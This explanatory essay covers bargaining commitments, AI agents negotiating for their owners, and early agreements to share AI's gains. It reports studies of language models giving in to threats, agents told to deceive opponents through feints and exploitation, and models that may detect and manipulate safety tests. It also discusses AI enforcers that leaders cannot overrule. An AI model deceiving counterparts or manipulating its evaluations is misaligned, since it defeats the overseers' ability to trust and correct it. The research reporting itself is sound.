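Ruth loses far more than Omar when he demands too much. The rule is meant only to ensure that he has nothing to gain by doing so, not to make him lose as much as she does.

Suppose Omar's agent sincerely thinks he deserves 55 units. If both agents insisted on their own figures, their owners would get nothing. Under the rule, Ruth's agent accepts almost 91 per cent of the time, so Omar averages about 50 units and Ruth about 41. The roughly 9 per cent risk of conflict may be tolerable for one sale of a pump. But if the agents have the same disagreement in ten separate negotiations, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one will break down, which would be alarming if a breakdown meant war.

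How often an agent should refuse depends on how much a refusal hurts the other side. In Chicken, with Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoffs, a driver who has committed to driving straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −9 in a crash. If 3 is the fair payoff, the other driver can swerve just under six times in seven and still leave the committed driver with less than 3. The more a clash hurts the person making the demand, the less often the other side has to refuse to deter them. If Omar lost only 1 unit by blocking the ditch, rather than 10, Ruth's agent could pay him only about one time in 31 and still deter him. If the agent doesn't know how much he would lose, it can't choose a safe rate and may have to refuse every time.

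### Where the idea came from

An earlier version didn't use probabilities. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, imagined two programs that play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. If one insists on a bargain that gives it 14 and its partner 9, the partner should refuse, because otherwise every program that can read its code will offer it the same bargain. But the partner can safely accept 10 points when the other program gets 11, because the other program would have got 12 from the fair bargain and so gains nothing by holding a different idea of fairness. Yudkowsky didn't know whether anyone had proposed this before. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) put the idea into mathematical form by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't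 feel exploited.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each side what the *other* side thinks it deserves. Omar would get 50 units, Ruth would get 45, and 5 would be wasted. This wastes less than the 9 units that probabilistic refusal loses on average, and it never leads to conflict. Neither neighbour has a reason to exaggerate, since each one's claim affects only the other's share. Other commenters objected that if Ruth can cut Omar's share without losing anything herself, she can also threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making each side lose a little when it claims more than the other thinks fair.

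Some waste seems unavoidable. Arbital reports an earlier proof by Armstrong that no bargaining method can both always reach an efficient outcome and give people no reason to lie about their preferences.

The rule is also more lenient than most people. In the *ultimatum game*, one person proposes how to split $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Arbital gives the following acceptance rates from one experiment, and the third column shows the rates its own formula recommends.

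| Offer | People who accept | Acceptance under the rule | Proposer's average when facing people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $5 | 96% | 100% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | 83% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | 71% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | 62% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | 55% | $1.80 |

Responders can have reason to be harsher when proposers don't know whom they are dealing with. If Ruth accepts $3 seven times in ten, a proposer who offers it keeps $4.90 on average, less than the $5 from a fair offer. But if more than one responder in 14 accepts $3 nine times in ten, and the rest act like Ruth, offering everybody $3 earns more than offering $5. An AI agent that follows the rule exactly could therefore attract unfair demands because other agents are too lenient.

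People are also much more willing to accept $2 when the experimenter doesn't let the proposer offer more. They seem to respond to the proposer's choice as well as the size of the offer. To do the same, Ruth's agent would have to know what else Omar could have offered.

An AI system must also see the demand clearly. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who takes resources from a responder who can see only imperfectly how much was taken. Conflict sometimes breaks out even though both know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when the responder's view is poorer. In repeated dealings, the responder can deter aggressive claims if the claimant sees the same evidence, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responder sees it.

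Random refusals raise a similar difficulty. If Ruth's agent draws its random numbers in private, Omar can't tell whether he was unlucky or the agent refuses more often than it admits. The agents could instead use a random draw that both can check. It is harder to decide whether an agent should ever change its standard of fairness. If Ruth's agent moves its standard towards whatever others demand, they have a reason to demand more. But if it never changes its standard, it can't correct a mistaken one.

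### How language models have responded to threats

Designing a policy is easier than getting a language model to follow it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can treat a threat against a surrogate goal exactly like a real one, using 101 scenarios written with the help of GPT-4. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an expensive listing in its directory. In a second version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Every scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

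In early trials, some models seemed never to give in to threats. Others, even strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this comes from the models' training text, in which few threats are pointless. In a story, even someone who makes an odd threat, such as to bake nine very salty loaves, probably has a reason to think the other person would mind.

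The researchers then rewrote the instructions so that models would respond in more varied ways and ignore pointless threats. The models' later behaviour therefore partly reflects these instructions and doesn't show how often the models would give in without them. For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 answers and compared how often the model gave in to threats to burn money with how often it had originally given in to the real threat.

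Simply telling a model about the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it further on example responses or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model first checked whether the message threatened the surrogate goal, then rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and finally answered the rewritten version in a fresh context that didn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method and further training matched the original responses about equally well.

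The three-step method had the fewest side effects. If the model finds no threat to the surrogate goal at the first step, it answers the original message as usual. The other methods sometimes changed its behaviour in other situations. The team checked for this with standard tests of ability and 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat.

The experiments relied heavily on versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late 2023, so they provide little evidence of how often current models give in. They suggest that a written instruction may not reliably make an agent respond at a precise rate, and probabilistic refusal also requires a precise rate. It might be safer to have the model identify the demand and ordinary software calculate the probability and draw the random number.

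### Programs that deceive and agents that commit

Omar's agent might also try to mislead Ruth's about what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well deception works when agents can read each other's programs. They had the language model Kimi K2 write programs for both sides in a series of ten matches, and repeated the series ten times. Before each new match, the model could read the other side's previous program and see what had happened. Some agents had instructions only to score as much as possible, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive whenever it would help.

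The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. In the coin game, each player gains a point for a coin of their own colour and loses two when the other player takes one. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't score substantially more than their opponents. The agents told not to deceive put much of their effort into countermeasures, which may be why. Since the same model wrote both programs, the result doesn't show how a skilled deceiver would do against an opponent that is poor at reading programs.

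Deceptive labels may not help much either. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether models could predict if a program would cooperate, o4-mini was still right 84 per cent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied commitments that nobody can use as a threat. Their agents were simple learning systems, not language models. In each round, every agent proposes an action, sees the other agents' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If everyone commits, the environment makes them carry out the plan. If anyone declines, each agent is free to choose its own action.

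In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. They also learned to defect without a joint commitment, and to reject any plan in which they would cooperate while the other agent defected. Agents that learned independently, with no way to commit, ended up defecting. In another game, players could gain only if one gave up 1 point so that the other could win 2. The agents learned to take turns, but only after Zhu and colleagues let them commit to several rounds at once.

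The method also worked in groups of two, three, five and ten agents who could each contribute to a common fund. More than 99 per cent of joint proposals received unanimous agreement. A training rule helped by penalising proposals that left any agent worse off than acting independently.

A commitment takes effect only if everybody accepts it, so no agent gains by committing first. But in these games the agents could all benefit from an obvious, fairly even arrangement. The experiments don't test what happens when one agent thinks it deserves 55 units and another thinks 50 is fair. They also rely on an environment that enforces every agreement.

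There is less evidence on whether language models endorse rash commitments. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced tests for commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, but it had no results to report. It expects models to make clear mistakes in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and isn't sure how much tests on current models will reveal about later ones. In informal use, it found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of background.

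### What developers fix in advance

The companies that train these models also have to choose between firm rules and judgment. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour and leaves the model to apply them, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first when its aims conflict, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

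Under the constitution, Claude should hold to its firm rules even when it can't immediately answer an argument for breaking them. This works like Ruth's policy of refusing. If no argument can get a model to break a rule, people have less reason to search for one. The rules also restrict Claude's own actions but don't require it to stop other people from doing the same things. So if someone says "help me with one attack or I will carry out two," the rule against helping with attacks doesn't give Claude a reason to help.

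In ordinary negotiations, the constitution leaves more to judgment. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. So an agent acting for Ruth may keep quiet about the most she would pay but shouldn't invent a rival offer.

OpenAI's approach starts from the people the model serves. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, lists preventing serious harm to users and others among the company's aims. In March 2026, OpenAI explained why models should follow a chain of command, consisting of the Model Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users, rather than pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.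 For example, an agent acting for Ruth shouldn't give her money to Omar because it thinks he would use it better.

This still leaves some room for interpretation. When it is unclear how the Model Spec applies, OpenAI wants the Spec's preamble, which sets out the company's goals, to help resolve the question.

Anthropic's combination of firm rules and judgment resembles the savings rule in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, since both set a firm limit and allow discretion within it. But someone still has to choose the fair share and decide how much risk of conflict to accept, because neither honesty nor obedience determines how often Ruth's agent should refuse a demand for 60 units.

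### What an agent should leave to the people it acts for

Ruth's agent can safely handle many things alone. It can haggle over the price of a pump within limits she has set, make offers she can withdraw, and accept plans that bind her only if everyone else agrees. If it makes a mistake, she loses little or can correct it.

She should make other commitments herself. She should decide what division she considers fair, since any error in that standard will affect every negotiation. The agent shouldn't threaten to harm anyone on her behalf without her approval, bind her for years, or give up its ability to take new instructions. It should also make promises that an outsider could check. Schelling notes that enforcing a promise requires someone who can punish a breach and a way to tell that one has occurred. An outsider could check a promise to clear the ditch by 1 March, but the neighbours may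 disagree about whether a promise to treat Omar fairly has been kept.

Threats are harder to leave to Ruth because her agent would naturally consult her after Omar has threatened to block the ditch, when she will be tempted to pay 30 units to avoid losing 50. If he knows the agent will call her, he has a reason to make the threat. She needs to choose the policy in September, before anyone has threatened her, and let the agent apply it.

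She could make an exception for emergencies by having the agent handle threats of up to 50 units of damage and call her about anything worse. If Omar expects her to give in when the agent calls, this gives him a reason to threaten 51. The exception is safe only if she has also decided in advance how she will respond to those calls, and Omar believes she will stick to that decision.

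## Should states and companies share AI's gains before knowing who will lead?

Ruth does best to settle her policy while nobody is threatening her. Similarly, while nobody knows who will end up with the wealth that AI may create, governments and companies can agree how to share it.

The most ambitious proposal in Forethought's essay on early agreements is that the United States and China divide future resources in advance. If each were equally likely to win, the gains from agreeing would be worth nearly as much as the whole prize. Apart from either country's own interests, the essay argues that a single winner could impose its values on everyone and leave people nowhere else to go, whereas two systems could compete and learn from each other.

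The essay also covers deals between individuals. Suppose that Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if AI greatly expands the economy and 10 if it doesn't, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, and Bob has logarithmic utility. Bob promises Annie 30 units in the good case, and she promises him 8 in the bad one. Her expected holdings rise from 55 units to 66, and his certainty equivalent rises from 31.6 to 35.5.

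Such deals are hard to enforce when people stake wealth they don't have yet. If a government auctions rights to sunlight or distant stars, as the US did with radio spectrum, people can put money in escrow today and the winner can bid with it. But if the government gives every citizen an equal share, the money people have today may be tiny compared with what is at stake. Most common-law courts also won't let people sign away income from a contract that doesn't exist yet.

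### Promising a share of extreme profits

A company can also make a promise to the public instead of bargaining with a rival. According to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested that AI firms commit in advance to donating much of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A shorter paper from the same project, also called *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profits that no firm could earn without AI breakthroughs that transform the economy. The donated money should benefit humanity broadly and, in particular, make up for harm done by the AI that earned it.

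*Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way for cases where taxes may not capture enough of a monopolist's profits. The clause also gives a company a way to show that it is working for the common good.

A promise to share AI's gains costs least while a windfall is unlikely. If a company sees a 1 per cent chance of earning $1 trillion, promising a tenth of it costs $1 billion on average. Once the trillion is certain, the same promise costs $100 billion. This rising cost means a company will be most tempted to drop the promise when it starts to matter.

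No leading AI company is known to have adopted the clause. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's profit cap, which in 2019 limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and reserved anything beyond that for its non-profit parent. OpenAI removed the cap when it reorganised in October 2025 and instead gave the non-profit about a quarter of the company's shares. The non-profit may receive more from the shares than it would have under the cap if profits are large but not enormous, but the cap was meant for enormous profits.

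### A safety promise that changed

Anthropic's best-known promise, which was about safety, also changed as it became harder to keep. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, models that reached certain levels of capability would need stricter safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't put these in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer promises a pause. It kept its existing safeguards, but some more demanding ones, such as protecting its models from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry.

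Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When announcing the revised policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that governments had been slow to act and that a company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

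In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz treats the change to Anthropic's policy as a matter of trust. The discussion of that essay quotes Yudkowsky as saying he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

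Even so, Williams and Freund came to see the revision more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about this to a commitment the company wouldn't keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". Commenters on the piece still disagree about whether the original wording implied that Anthropic would pause alone.

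Under the new policy, Anthropic will follow some of its stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This protects it from being the only one to slow down, but if every company makes the same promise, they can all wait for one another without breaking it.

In November 2026 Anthropic did pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But it chose to do this at the time, so the pause could not have reassured competitors in advance as a credible commitment would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for a law that would set the pace for every developer.

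### Would a deal between great powers hold?

No court can bind the United States and China the way a law can bind competing companies. By November 2026 the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Such a hotline would require much less of the two countries than an agreement to share power.

Suppose the two powers have agreed to take 5,000 units each, and then the United States pulls ahead. If it broke the agreement, it would face the same gamble as before, between 10,000 units and 1. With logarithmic utility, that gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 92.5 per cent. The threshold is about 70 per cent with square-root utility, and 50 per cent for a power that values every unit equally.

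So enforcement only has to keep the leader from being nearly certain that a breach would succeed. Sanctions and a bad reputation are unlikely to be enough, because a power that has won everything no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Forethought considers several alternatives.

One option is for both sides to grow in proportion and retaliate against small breaches. This replaces one enormous temptation with many smaller ones, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. It works only if each side can see what the other is building, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about the future. The nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites and inspections to meet the first condition. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty helped with the second by limiting defences, so that each side remained vulnerable to retaliation. Each rival in AI might similarly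 leave the other a way to disable its systems. But a country might be able to develop the decisive technology in secret.

Each side could also hand some decisions to AI systems that its own leaders can't overrule. Such a system might retaliate against the other side's breaches, in proportion to their size, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Or it might punish its own side for a breach. In the example, it would have to destroy more than half of the 10,000 units to make a successful breach unprofitable. Inspectors would have to verify what the system would do, which may be no easier than checking for secret weapons. A system that can't be overruled is also dangerous if it mistakes an accident for a breach.

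A third possibility is a jointly built enforcer, such as a military force controlled by AI systems that both powers have designed to uphold the agreement. In the past, great powers would have had reason to capture any enforcer strong enough to restrain them. Forethought suggests that the motives of a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Current systems fall well short of that. Anthropic avoids guarantees about sabotage in its policy because models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

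The powers could also come to depend on each other gradually, as members of the European Union did when they merged their trade policies and many of their currencies. Forethought mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib (2025) that rival powers develop the most advanced AI together. These methods can reinforce one another, and Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture would work. But because nobody has tried them, leaders may not want to stake their countries on them.

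### Agreeing for twenty years at a time

If the powers don't trust their judgment about the distant future, they could agree only on the resources they expect to use in the next 20 years and negotiate again near the end of that period. A mistake would then last 20 years rather than forever. They would also learn whether the inspections worked and whether they still trusted the AI advice behind the original deal.

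The drawback is that the next agreement will reflect who is ahead when the sides negotiate it. Suppose another 10,000 units will be at stake after the first term. As of today, each side is equally likely to be leading by then, and they will divide the surplus equally, as in the earlier calculation. The last column gives each side's certainty equivalent today.

| Leader's chance of taking everything | Leader's share | Other side's share | Value to each side today |
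| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,989 | 3,011 | 4,587 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,052 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |

The two sides lose fairly little by waiting if the leader would then have a 90 per cent chance of winning, but they lose almost all the insurance they could have had if the leader could take everything.

An end date can also start a race. For example, each side might be able to spend 1,000 units on a crash programme shortly before the first term ends. If only one side does so, its chance of taking everything rises from 50 to 90 per cent. If both do, the odds stay even. Each side ends up with 5,000 units if neither races and 4,000 if both do. If only one races, it gets 5,989 and the other gets 3,011. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up 1,000 units worse off than if neither had. If they foresee this,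 they may start preparing well before the end date, and the first agreement may collapse early.

The main historical precedent, *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), has no fixed end date. Twelve governments signed it, and it came into force in June 1961. It allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible.

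As the 30 years came to an end, the parties tightened the rules. In 1988 they had agreed on a convention to regulate mining, but it needed the support of every state with a territorial claim. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* recounts that Australia and France turned against it and pushed for stronger environmental protection. The result was a protocol, negotiated in Madrid in 1991, that bans mining. Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* reports that American negotiators refused to sign without a withdrawal clause.

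The ban doesn't expire in 2048, though many people believe it does. Until then, lifting it requires the agreement of all the treaty's voting members. From 2048, any one of them can call a review conference. Under Article 25, reproduced in the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*, the conference can change the protocol only if a majority of the parties agree, including three-quarters of the states that were voting members when the protocol was adopted.

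The Antarctic Treaty's terms continue unless enough states agree to change them, so no state gains bargaining power just because a date has arrived. An AI agreement could copy this. But no signatory could have come to dominate the world by breaking the Antarctic Treaty, so the treaty's survival is weak evidence of how a country would behave if breaking an agreement could let it do so.

### Do more countries join if they sign before they learn?

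Economists have studied the timing of climate treaties in more detail. In their usual model, each country first decides whether to join. Members then cut emissions by the amount that is best for the group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

*International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) makes a case for signing climate treaties early. Similar countries form coalitions more easily, and countries are more alike before they know which of them climate change will hurt most. Better science could therefore do harm if it arrived before the treaty was signed.

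*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) also found that learning usually makes countries collectively worse off, but for a different reason. In its model, every country faces the same unknown harm. Suppose there are twelve countries. Emitting a unit benefits the emitting country by 1 and harms each of the twelve by *γ*. A group of *n* countries gains by cutting emissions only if *nγ* is at least 1. The stable treaty is the smallest group that meets this condition. If one member left, the rest would start emitting again, so nobody wants to leave. In a larger group, a member could leave and still benefit from the others' cuts.

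The table assumes *γ* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and measures losses against a world in which all twelve countries cut their emissions.

| What the countries know | Members | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *γ* is 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 |
| *γ* is 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| Only that both values are equally likely | 4 | 20.8 on average |

When countries learn first, their treaty has six members on average instead of four, yet they lose 25.2 units on average. Fewer countries join when the harm is severe than when it is slight.

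But the countries in the last row never learn *γ*, while real countries that sign early will keep learning. Kolstad and Ulph also considered countries that sign first and set their emissions after learning *γ*. *Uncertainty, Learning and International Environmental Agreements* (Ulph, Pintassilgo and Finus, 2018) reports that this arrangement was best in only a small proportion of cases.

In *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, Finus and Pintassilgo (2009) let countries choose how much to cut emissions, whereas Kolstad and Ulph's countries in effect cut everything or nothing. The results then depend on what the countries are unsure about and whether members of the agreement can compensate one another.

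| What is uncertain | Without payments between members | With payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total benefit of cutting emissions | Learning helps, whether before or after signing | The same |
| Who will benefit most | The more countries learn, the worse they do | Learning before signing is best if there are at least ten countries |
| Both | Learning before signing is worst if there are fewer than 29 countries | Learning before signing is best if there are at least five |

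The second row assumes at least four countries. When countries know who will benefit most and can't pay one another, only the two with the most to gain form a treaty. When they can pay one another, the differences between them become an advantage, because those with the most to gain can pay others to join and share the work of cutting emissions. Finus and Pintassilgo consider the last row the most realistic for climate change. The published version, *The role of uncertainty and learning* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2013), concludes that ignorance helps only in exceptional conditions.

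Other work with payments reached similar results. Fujita extended Na and Shin's three-country model to any number of countries and found no significant difference between committing before learning and negotiating afterwards. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) used a richer model with varied world regions and also reached a more favourable view of learning.

Risk aversion favours early agreement between rival powers, but here it can favour waiting. Ulph and colleagues found that strongly risk-averse countries usually do better by learning before they sign a climate treaty. In their model, climate damage hits all countries alike, so they can't insure one another against it. Risk-averse countries also give extra weight to the worst case, which makes cutting emissions worthwhile for a smaller group, so a treaty they sign early may have fewer members.

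A race for dominance is most like the second row of the table, because the powers know roughly what the prize is but not who will win it. Learning does the most harm in this case, and payments are unlikely to help, since the winner would have no reason to make them. An agreement to prevent AI accidents that would hurt everyone is closer to the first row, where signing early does better in Kolstad and Ulph's model and learning first does better in Finus and Pintassilgo's.

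### When people don't understand what they are signing

These models assume that everyone understands the terms, but people may sell something before they know what it is worth. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares, and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

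The same could happen with claims on resources from AI. Someone might sell their claim because they can't imagine needing more than they have, and later think of many good uses for it. If AI has also made their labour less valuable, they may be unable to earn the money back, and would then regret both their reasoning and the outcome.

One safeguard in Forethought's essay is a test of understanding that people must pass before signing a deal. A strict test would exclude many people who would have gained from a deal, and those who passed might mostly be the wealthy and well informed. Societies disagree about how much understanding to require of people who want to donate an organ or end their lives. No authority could set such a test for the United States and China.

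Another safeguard is a rule for cancelling bad deals. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by serious mistake, but rarely because they judged badly. Parties could agree that a future AI model will cancel their deal if it finds that the terms were foolish given what they could have known at the time. But the people most at risk of signing a foolish deal may be the least likely to include such a clause, so it might have to be compulsory. Deals would also become less reliable as courts or AIs cancelled more of them.

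It would be simpler to cap the share of their future resources that people can stake, for example at 10 per cent, as Forethought suggests. A cap limits the damage from a bad decision without anyone having to judge the decision. How much benefit is lost depends on why people want to trade. In the earlier example, Ava bought the right to Ben's resources if a certain moral theory proves correct. Under a 10 per cent cap, she could buy only 5 of his 50 units and would get only a tenth of the benefit.

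The two great powers would lose much less from the same cap. Suppose they agree only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units. At even odds, this raises each side's certainty equivalent from 100 units to about 3,000, which is almost 60 per cent of the gain from an equal split. The gain is so large because the first thousand units matter most to a loser who would otherwise have almost nothing. The deal would also be easier to enforce than an equal split, because the leader would gain much less by breaking it. With logarithmic utility, and if failure would again leave it with 1 unit, the leader would break the deal only if it was about 99 per cent sure of success.
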